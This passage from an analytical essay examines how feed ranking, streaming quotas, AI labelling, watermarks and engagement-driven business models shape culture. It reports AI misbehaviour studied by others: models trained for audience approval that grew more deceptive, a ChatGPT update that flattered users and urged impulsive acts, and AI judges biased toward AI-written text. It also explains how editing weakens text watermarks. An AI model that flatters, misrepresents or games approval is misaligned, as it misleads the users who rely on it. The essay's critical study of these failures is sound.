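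A platform could probably do better, since it has far more than 20 posts to choose from. But the audit left everyone's feed unchanged, so it can't show how people would react to months of getting what they asked for. Platforms also rarely know what users would choose on reflection. One way to find out is to let users set the ranking themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

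The experiment on partisan hostility, which lowered people's anger only temporarily, changed real feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper that *Science* published in 2025, describes the method. The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which identified hostile or antidemocratic political posts. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved such posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

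People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Time spent on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly, and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and longer experiment. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The rankers worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, but only on desktop computers. Two promoted bridging posts, and one of those also moved toxic posts down. Of the other three, one added news from credible sources, another replaced political posts with ones that an AI model predicted both parties would value, and the third showed politicians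 and groups defying their stereotypes.

Across all five rankers, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

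The drop in polarization barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the study had ten main outcomes. If none had really changed, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. However, the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, and the result is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found, so the effect is probably real, though small. The ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones looks like the best of the five, because it significantly reduced polarization without a significant decline in people's experience.

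The main outcomes in these three studies were political, emotional, or measures of platform use. None tested whether jokes, music or writing styles became more varied. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw, so someone with access to those records could calculate an effective number for each ranker's feeds.

An experiment that gives a few thousand volunteers a new ranking would still miss the effect on people who make things, because so small a change gives a musician no reason to write differently. A musician might write differently if the ranking changed across the whole platform, and the change in what people produce could matter more than the change in what they see. A better test of cultural effects would switch the ranking for whole language communities, chosen at random, and measure both what people produce and what they see.

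Such a test would need a real platform's cooperation, because the diversity of real content is hard to recreate on a mock platform, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) points out. Simulating users with language models is easier, but the models' shared quirks would affect a test of variety.

### Quotas and discoverability laws

Some governments require streaming services to promote particular kinds of culture. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires European works to make up at least 30% of a streaming service's catalogue and requires the service to give them prominence. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 has no catalogue quota but requires services to promote and recommend Canadian programs.

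Prominence is harder to check than a catalogue quota, which is easy to verify. A broadcaster can reserve prime time for local programs, but a streaming service shows each subscriber a different page. Idiz argues in *Legislating “Cultural Diversity” for Global Streamers* that nobody can really enforce the prominence rules as written. The laws define prominence loosely, and regulators have said they will not interfere with the algorithms or ask how they work. A service could therefore put a row of European films so far down the page that few people reach it.

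Grece and Tran, in *Promotion of European works*, a presentation for the European Audiovisual Observatory, found that the average European share of subscription catalogues was 32% in February 2025, which meets the quota. They also compared catalogues with viewing time in nine EU countries in 2024.

| Origin | Share of TV seasons | Share of TV viewing | Share of films | Share of film viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
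| United States | 53% | 63% | 51% | 56% |
| All European works | 23% | 24% | 32% | 32% |
| Viewer's own EU country | 3% | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| Other EU countries | 10% | 6% | 16% | 11% |

The European rows also include British works. European works' share of viewing roughly matches their share of the catalogue, but this doesn't show that the quota increased viewing. Services may stock what people already want to watch, and the comparison has no figures from before the quota.

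The trade outlet IBC reported that an earlier study, covering the same number of countries in 2022 and 2023, found that European works made up a smaller share of viewing than of catalogues. The improvement since then could be real, or it could arise because the two studies used viewing data from different companies.

The table suggests that the quota is a poorly targeted way to preserve local culture. Series from the viewer's own country get a much larger share of viewing than of the catalogue, while series from other EU countries get a smaller one. Yet a Danish series counts as much as a French one toward a service's quota in France. Viewing of European works is also unusually concentrated on a few hits, so the effective number of works can be small even when their share of viewing time is respectable.

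The quota may have done more for production than for viewing. CEPA's *Au revoir Lupin AVMS squeezes European streaming*, an opinion piece, credits the quota with encouraging streamers to make more European shows, but countries also introduced tax incentives, which could explain the increase. The Commission has postponed its next revision of the directive to the first quarter of 2027, according to Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026). It could use the revision to require large services to test promoting local works to randomly chosen subscribers and report what those subscribers go on to watch.

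In December 2025, Quebec's legislature unanimously adopted a law that goes further, Bill 109. It lets the province set minimum levels of French-language content on services such as Netflix and Spotify, as BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025) reports. The law also covers makers of smart TVs and other connected devices but leaves key obligations to later regulations, according to Blakes' *Bill 109 passes Quebec to regulate French language content discoverability*.

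The law had still not taken effect by August 2026, so it offers no evidence about what people watch or hear. It had also become part of a trade dispute between Canada and the United States. In *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online…*, Geist (2026), who opposes the law, expects a constitutional challenge and predicts that services will meet a French quota partly by cutting English titles. That would raise the French share without giving anyone more French culture. If the quota is loosely written, services might also meet it with AI-generated songs in French.

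### Chatbots, AI search and shopping agents

These laws assume that a service has a catalogue or a list. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that such rules fail for generative AI because it has "no editorial gate to regulate". Media law can require a broadcaster to carry other viewpoints, but a chatbot generates its answers from billions of parameters, without an editor selecting what to include. The paper concludes that the law should instead govern how developers choose training data and align models.

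The argument works well for a wedding toast, because a regulator can't require 30% of a toast to be European when nobody can trace its sentences to particular works. Several toasts would make a small list to pick from at random, but that would address variety rather than any one culture's share.

AI search is different because it does have a ranked list of pages, though the user may never see it. The system gives some of those pages to a model, which writes the answer. If someone asks for a good novel set in Montreal, a diversity term in the ranking could make sure the model reads some French-language reviews. The model might still recommend the same English novel every time, so a regulator would also need to count how often each book appears in the answers.

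A shopping agent also chooses from a list, but it may buy only one item. Maximal marginal relevance then has no effect, because there are no earlier picks to compare with. Variety has to come from different customers getting different items. Suppose three novels have relevance scores of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.80 for a thousand similar customers. An agent that always buys the best match buys the same novel a thousand times, for an effective number of 1. Choosing among the three at random raises the effective number to 3 and lowers average relevance by only 0.023. Random choice makes sense for novels, but not when a customer asks for the cheapest batteries.

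So rules about selection could cover these systems even though they don't show a visible list. The existing laws may still not cover them. Quebec's law applies to platforms that offer audio and video, and a chatbot that only recommends a film may not count as one.

Abiri and Towfigh also go too far when they call the majority's dominance in a model irreversible. Fine-tuning on people's survey answers brought models close to the human level of variety, although this doesn't prove that it restored knowledge missing from the training data. Their claim that the choice of training data matters is better supported.

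### Choosing what models learn from

Choosing training data is also a form of selection, because only the texts that a developer includes can influence the next model. If more and more of those texts come from older models, small biases can build up even though no user sees a ranking.

A minority style might make up 20% of human writing, and models might use such styles only half as often as they appear in the training data. If the first model learns from human writing and each later model learns only from the previous one's output, the style makes up 10% of the first model's output, 5% of the second's, and about 0.6% of the fifth's. If human writing always makes up half of the training data, the style levels off at about 13% of the training data and 7% of the models' output. Keeping human data therefore prevents the style from disappearing but does not remove the models' bias against it.

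A filter that removed all AI-written text would keep the style at 20% of the training data. Real filters make mistakes, which are also a form of selection. Suppose a quality filter accepts 90% of ordinary writing but only 60% of writing in the minority style, perhaps because it treats the style's spelling as errors. The style then falls from 20% to about 14% of the data, even if people wrote every word. Developers should check which kinds of human writing a filter rejects before using it.

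Because human archives go out of date, developers also need new human writing. They could pay for work from communities that the filters tend to exclude, and record who wrote it so that later filtering doesn't rely on guesses about authorship.

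## Labelling AI content and certifying human work

A record of who wrote a text would help developers choose training data. It could also help readers and the AI assistants that choose texts for them. If those assistants favor AI-written text, they will push writers toward AI prose even where readers don't prefer it, which is a form of blind selection. Labels are one proposed remedy for this.

### Whether AI models favor AI-written text

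*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a person and others by five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same five models then acted as assistants, comparing a human and an AI description of the same item and recommending one. They saw each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Thirteen human research assistants also chose between the human texts and those by the two GPT models, without knowing who had written which.

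| Share choosing the AI version | People, GPT-4's text | Models, GPT-4's text | People, GPT-3.5's text | Models, GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Models might prefer AI text simply because it is better, so Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the gap between the models' preference for it and people's. That gap was 53 percentage points for product descriptions written by GPT-4 and disappeared for film summaries written by GPT-3.5. A gap as large as 53 points would hurt sellers who can't or won't pay for an AI writer, an expense the researchers call a "gate tax".

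The human comparison is weak because only six people judged each kind of item. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agree that larger and more varied panels are needed. They also suggest that the models may treat a familiar style of prose as evidence that the product is good.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 of the original choices to test whether each model favors its own prose or all of them favor the same kind. It found that the preference was mostly shared. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, 77% to 95% of the time. A model's extra preference for its own text was about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are public.

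Five assistants that share a taste are worse for cultural variety than five with different tastes. Shoppers can't escape the shared taste by switching assistants, and sellers have a single style to imitate.

Models may favor their own text more strongly in other settings. According to an abstract of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models screening résumés preferred those they had written themselves, even when content quality was controlled. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across major models.

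Two other experiments found no such preference. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one anecdote in 99 styles. They paired 30 of Queneau's versions, in English translation, with versions by GPT-4 and asked which better matched the intended style. Without labels, 13 AI models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time, and people chose it 55.3% of the time. Relative to people, the models were slightly biased against AI text.

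Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed prose style from the comparison. Ten models each repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections. Most gave their own selections higher average scores. But the models showed no overall preference for their own after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

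So the preference seems to depend on the task and on the prose. The strongest case is product descriptions, but that evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. Anyone who wants to label products to keep shopping assistants fair should first repeat the test with current models and more people.

### How to find out who made a work

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance data | A camera or program attaches a signed note saying how it made or changed a file | A screenshot or file conversion can remove the note |
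| Watermark | A model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its output | Rewriting weakens it, and checking it takes a secret key |
| Detector | A program looks for phrasing typical of AI | Some people write that way |
| Self-declaration | The creator states what AI did | Creators can lie or be vague |
| Human-made certificate | An organization vouches that a person made the work | It may have only the creator's word |

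The main standard for signed provenance data is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. Text loses this data when someone copies and pastes it, so AI companies watermark the wording itself.

The United Nations University describes a simple kind of watermark. Each time the model chooses a word, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as "green", and the model leans toward green words. Suppose the green list is half the vocabulary. A 200-word text by someone who doesn't know the key should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. If the text has 130, then:

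z = (130 − 100)/√50 = 4.24

Unmarked text would score that high only about one time in 90,000, so a model with this key very probably wrote at least part of the text.

Anthropic uses a different method for its Claude models, described in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, a model normally picks between them with a random number. Claude uses a number calculated from the key and the preceding few words. Over many sentences, both words should appear about as often as they would without the watermark. This matters for cultural drift because a watermark that always favored the same words would itself be a shared quirk.

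Editing weakens the pattern quickly because each choice depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the test for the next few. Suppose each green list in the 200-word example depends on the previous four words, and an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random. The chance that a word and the four before it all survive is 0.75⁵, or 24%. The expected number of green words falls from 130 to about 107, and z falls to 1.0, a score that about one in six unmarked texts would reach.

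OpenAI's own figures show a similar drop. Its detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag about 1% of unmarked ones, but 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

At an error rate of 1%, a site that checked a million human works would mislabel 10,000 of them. If the site also held 10,000 AI works and the detector caught 80% of them, or 8,000, more than half of the flagged works would be human. Requiring a z of at least 4.24 would reduce the mislabelled human works to about 11, but the detector would miss more AI works. A site should use this stricter setting if it publicly labels people's work, but the looser one is enough if it only wants to estimate how much of its catalogue is AI-made, because it can correct the estimate for the errors.

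A missing watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote a text, so watermarks can't certify human work. The text may be too short for a watermark to be detected, or another company's model may have written it, since Anthropic's key can't detect other companies' watermarks.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this duty began on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2. That grace period has now ended. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher figure applying to large companies.

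In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how companies can comply. The Commission says that about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, about half of them small and new companies. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as signatories.

The duty to label content visibly is much narrower. It covers deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text is exempt if it has had genuine human review or editorial control and someone is legally responsible for publishing it. The law therefore requires only a hidden mark for much written culture, such as novels and wedding toasts.

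Few people can detect those marks in text. In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022 and later left OpenAI, says he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. Anyone can check an image for Claude's signed note, but Anthropic limits its text detector to organizations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, plus some businesses that must check their own output (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). OpenAI is also limiting access, starting with researchers, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. A story site that wanted to know which submissions came from a chatbot would have to ask each company for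 access and run each detector separately.

Barnes & Thornburg reports that California's transparency rules took effect in the same week as the EU's. They apply to large providers of AI images, video and audio, but not text. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, go further than either because they require hidden labels as well as visible labels on many kinds of AI content, including text.

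### What platforms and certifiers do

TikTok's labelling of AI videos shows that a platform can label AI content on a large scale, but the number of labels doesn't show how much of what people watch is AI-made. In music, for example, the streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These made up about a third of new uploads but only about 0.5% of listening. Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and also keeps them out of its recommendations, so the low listening figure can't show the effect of labels alone.

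Certificates identify human work rather than AI content. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Authors register a book and declare that a person wrote it, though they may still use AI for small jobs such as checking spelling. The scheme relies mainly on the author's honesty.

Stricter checking is possible but intrusive, and even recording people's typing apparently didn't keep all outside text out of the story chains. A certifier could ask novelists for dated drafts, but AI can write drafts too. Random audits in which authors discuss their choices with an editor would be harder to fake, but they would be expensive and favor authors who talk well about their work.

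### How labels change people's choices

The Queneau experiment tested how labels affect readers when the text stays the same. Of the 556 readers, one group saw no labels, another saw correct ones, and a third saw them reversed, with GPT-4's version labelled as human and Queneau's as AI.

| Share choosing the AI-written version | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
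| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Among people, the AI text lost 7.5 points when it was correctly labelled, enough to remove its lead but too little to drive readers away from it. When the labels were reversed, the AI text gained about 6 points from being presented as human work, so the better known a human-made certificate becomes, the more a cheat can gain by using it falsely.

Readers may also overlook a label if they like the work. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), AI-written advertisements did 21.2 percentage points worse when people recognized them as AI, but still beat human ones after the researchers applied that penalty. In the same study, 29.4% of participants chose an AI advertisement knowing what it was. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. A researcher quoted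 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) is more optimistic about labels, citing evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know AI made something.

Participants in these experiments can choose the human version without paying more, so the results can't show whether a certificate would help a novelist earn a living. They also don't show whether labels make culture more varied, since readers who avoid AI romances might all move to the same human bestseller. A bookshop could test this by showing labels to randomly chosen customers and comparing the effective number of titles bought by those who saw labels and those who didn't.

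Partial labelling also carries the risk that people may assume anything without a label is human. Psychologists have seen something similar with fact-checks, where warnings on some false headlines made others without warnings seem more accurate. The EU's rules could have this effect because they require visible labels on so little text. To measure the effect, researchers could label half of the AI stories on a page and compare how people rate the other half with how they rate the same stories on a page with no labels.

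### How labels change AI judges

AI models reacted to the labels on Queneau's stories far more than people did. With correct labels, they chose AI text almost 20 points less often. Without labels they had shown no preference for AI text, so the labels made their choices less even-handed. The same thing happened when Haverals and Martin used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and in a second study in which 14 models judged stories written by all 14.

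The direction of a label's effect can change with its wording. Chae and colleagues found that models gave a selection an average score of 4.9 out of 7 when told it was "your own" and 4.5 when told it came from "another language model". The true source made almost no difference. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini rated a text about economic competition 0.28 lower.

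A label can therefore change an AI judge's choices without correcting its bias. If labels lowered the assistants' preference for GPT-4's product descriptions by the same 20 points, the assistants would still choose the AI version about 69% of the time, compared with 36% for people. In a task like Queneau's, the same label would penalize AI text that had no advantage before it was labelled.

Platforms have better options. A shopping assistant can compare products using lists of their features instead of the sales prose. An AI judge comparing two answers can first have both rewritten in one style. Żatuchin cites a study in which this cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. Neither method works for novels, because the prose is much of what readers are buying. For novels, the platform should hide the label from the AI judge, measure how far the judge's choices differ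 from those of a large group of readers, and correct the ranking accordingly. If the platform wants to favor human work, it can give that work a fixed bonus in the ranking, which outsiders can inspect more easily than a model's reaction to the word "AI".

### Labels for mixed work

Much new work is partly human and partly AI, and a watermark can misdescribe such work because it reflects only who chose the words. If a Yoruba poet has Claude translate her poems into English, the whole translation will carry Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every English word. If a writer gets a plot from Claude and writes the story himself, the story will have no watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for press offices that use Claude to translate or clean up their own drafts. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words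 for the watermark to be detected, and the EU exempts standard editing from marking.

Readers distinguish between text that AI wrote and text that AI edited. *LLM or Human?* (2026) had readers compare three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one written by AI, and one written by people and edited by AI. Among readers who knew which was which, 55% preferred the edited version. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people found AI-improved texts clearer and more exciting on the whole, but disagreed about whether they were more trustworthy or authentic than the originals.

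AI reviewers also rate papers differently depending on how much AI help is disclosed. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI reviewers rate 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, changing only the statement of how the authors had used AI. Compared with a statement of no AI use, statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered the ratings of three reviewers, and one that AI had done everything lowered those of all six. Some accepted papers would be rejected if they were simply reviewed again. In simulations with a single AI reviewer, the significant penalties for using an agent raised the share of accepted papers rejected on a second review by 8 to 18 percentage points.

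Authors who rely heavily on AI therefore have a reason to describe it as minor help. Many authors don't disclose their AI use at all. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate from early 2025 that about 40 journal papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Even honest disclosures can be vague, since "assist with writing this paper" might mean fixing commas or drafting the argument.

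A more useful label would show separately who planned, drafted and revised the work. Who planned it matters most for variety, because putting a person at the planning stage made AI-written stories more diverse. It is also the hardest to check, since a plot from a chatbot looks the same on the page as one the writer invented.

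## Regulating business models that reward engagement

If a site earns more from stories that hold attention, its owners have a reason to promote them and writers have a reason to supply them. Labels can tell readers how a story was made, but they don't change these incentives. Remedies for commercial pressure change what earns money or limit what firms may do to earn it.

### How revenue shapes what people make

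Advertisers pay a social media platform for views, so its revenue rises with the time people spend there. Engineers can't wait for revenue figures before ranking posts, so they train the ranking model to predict something they can measure immediately, such as watch time. Creators then make more of whatever the ranking promotes.

Suppose a platform shows one ad per minute of video. A cook can explain how to rescue a split sauce in one minute, or take six minutes and save the trick for the end. Suppose also that everyone finishes the short video, while half the viewers of the long one leave after two minutes and the other half finish it. The long video then averages four minutes of viewing and shows four times as many ads. A ranker trained on watch time will promote the long video, and other cooks will learn to delay the useful part of theirs.

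With chatbots, the business model affects the writing more directly because the product itself produces the text. The developer can train the model on users' reactions, so it learns to write in whatever way pleases users or keeps them talking.

### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this shorter chain in an experiment. Two small open models wrote competing sales pitches for a product, campaign statements for a candidate, or social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each picked the version they preferred, and training reinforced the majority's choice. In the variant shown here, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems.

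| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

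Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case, though the product description didn't list a material. The trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with their original versions. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

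The abstract makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. Its 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The gain in "sales" means winning more often with a simulated audience.

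The result is still worrying because rewarding these models for approval usually made them somewhat less honest, even though no one asked them to be dishonest. The study doesn't show how much a current large model would change, or whether the winning messages were less varied.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

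A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can make training favor flattery over frankness. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher overall (0.74 to 0.66) if ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering one does (0.72 to 0.68) if they make up 40%.

OpenAI's review process didn't catch the problem. It had no specific test for flattery before launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

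A firm can correct a chatbot's excessive agreement within days when users notice it and complain. A chatbot that agreed with people only a little too often might never provoke complaints. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but some people are satisfied for years with friends who never contradict them.

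### Whether subscriptions remove the pressure

ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so dropping ads doesn't remove the pressure to please users. A company with an ad-funded feed earns more from every extra minute people spend on it. A company that sells a chatbot for a flat monthly fee loses a little on every extra message, because it has to run the model, and gains when the customer renews. It therefore has less reason to waste people's time, but more reason to make the chatbot hard to give up.

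Good work can persuade subscribers to renew, and a subscriber who gets bad tax advice may cancel. But attachment also brings renewals, so a company whose companion chatbot helps a lonely subscriber make friends could lose that customer.

Firms need to convert free users into subscribers or earn money from them some other way. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said they would not influence its answers. Even if it keeps that promise, longer conversations leave more room for ads. Subscriptions are probably better than ads for culture, because their revenue doesn't rise with each minute of use, but removing the profit motive would require a public or non-profit service.

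### Hanson's case for more commercial pressure

Robin Hanson would let the market do more, because he thinks cultures have drifted for lack of strong selection between them. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that capitalism could select among cultures strongly enough to end the drift. Most people won't let capitalism control much more of human life, but they may let it control much of the world of AIs. His hope therefore depends on broadly human-level AI, or computer emulations of human brains, arriving before our civilization falls.

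He sees two ways this could fail. People might love AIs enough to protect them from market competition. Or they might fear AIs enough to require them to follow human culture, which would stop capitalism from evolving better-adapted AI cultures.

A commenter on the post asked why anyone would want AI cultures to be "more adaptive", when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Under capitalism, an AI gets copied if it makes money for its owner, whether or not it helps a culture last or helps its members survive and have children. The commenter pointed out that modern capitalist societies have much lower birth rates.

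I think this objection is right about the long run.

Profit tracks human welfare only while humans hold the spending power. If people do most of the buying, a firm that serves them badly loses money. If AI-run companies came to trade mainly with one another, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns they might, a culture could be very profitable without benefiting people.

Profit is an imperfect guide even now, since buyers in El and Zou's experiment preferred pitches from a model that had become less accurate. Someone who accepts Hanson's argument should still want rules against deception, because competition selects badly when buyers can't judge what they are buying.

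### Restricting addictive design in Europe

The European Commission has issued several preliminary findings on engagement under the Digital Services Act this year. Companies can contest such findings before a final decision, so these cases have no measured effects yet.

In February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender in a preliminary finding (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok already offered tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission thought users could dismiss them too easily. In July it made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026) put the possible fine at up to $12 billion in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.

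The Commission's November findings on TikTok go further than a remedy such as turning off autoplay, which may reduce viewing time but would leave the same kinds of video ranked highest. The findings concern the ranking itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described the case as "addressing a business model". Investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos and focused on those that were legal and within TikTok's rules but could do harm through repetition, such as videos about dieting or sadness. They concluded that TikTok's methods for diversifying feeds don't work and that tapping "not interested" stops helping after a while. *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

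The Commission wants TikTok to rank videos by what users say they want instead of by signals such as how long they watch. This could change culture more than any other measure here, because creators would have less reason to pad their videos. It wouldn't necessarily make feeds more varied, since people can ask for more of the same.

An earlier TikTok case, about advertising transparency, ended in binding commitments in December 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding*. If the current case ends the same way, TikTok could commit to introducing the new ranking in some whole language communities before others, a test that feed research still lacks.

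### Off switches and defaults

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on November 11, 2026, would cover far more businesses than the DSA. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies this proposal and the KIDS Act, a child-protection proposal from September, as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

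Companies would mostly have to let users turn off features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks (rewards for returning every day). The Commission considered requiring firms to turn attention-maximizing features off by default. It rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal advises the digital rights group EDRi, which had asked for off-by-default rules in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026).

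Whether autoplay is on or off by default could matter more than whether users can switch it off. If one user in ten ever changes the setting, an off switch stops autoplay for 10% of users, while an off-by-default rule stops it for 90%. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that such features be opt-in, but people who answer consultations aren't a random sample of users.

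According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), the Commission expects the Act to save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, and to cost businesses €678 million a year. These forecasts don't include a value for culture.

The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that "addictive design" has no clinical basis and that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television. The definition is loose, but the case for changing how a feed ranks content doesn't depend on addiction. A feed can favor things people would rather not watch even if no one is addicted to it. Lawmakers who justify a rule by addiction, however, may limit it to features that look addictive and leave the ranking unchanged.

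### Companion chatbots and children

The draft Act would also let users turn off features that AI systems use to prolong conversations by simulating a human relationship. The effect is less clear than with autoplay, because a video still plays without autoplay, but much of an AI companion's appeal is the simulated relationship.

Some American states have already acted. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for users who mention suicide. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and California requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. These reminders resemble the screen-time prompts that the Commission found too easy to dismiss. They also don't change the training objective, so a developer can still reward a companion for keeping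 people attached.

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The EU's KIDS Act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" weakens this rule, since a platform could keep watch time as its main signal and add a minor one.

Other countries restrict access instead. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, and the British government plans a ban for the same age group.

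### Advertising limits and taxes

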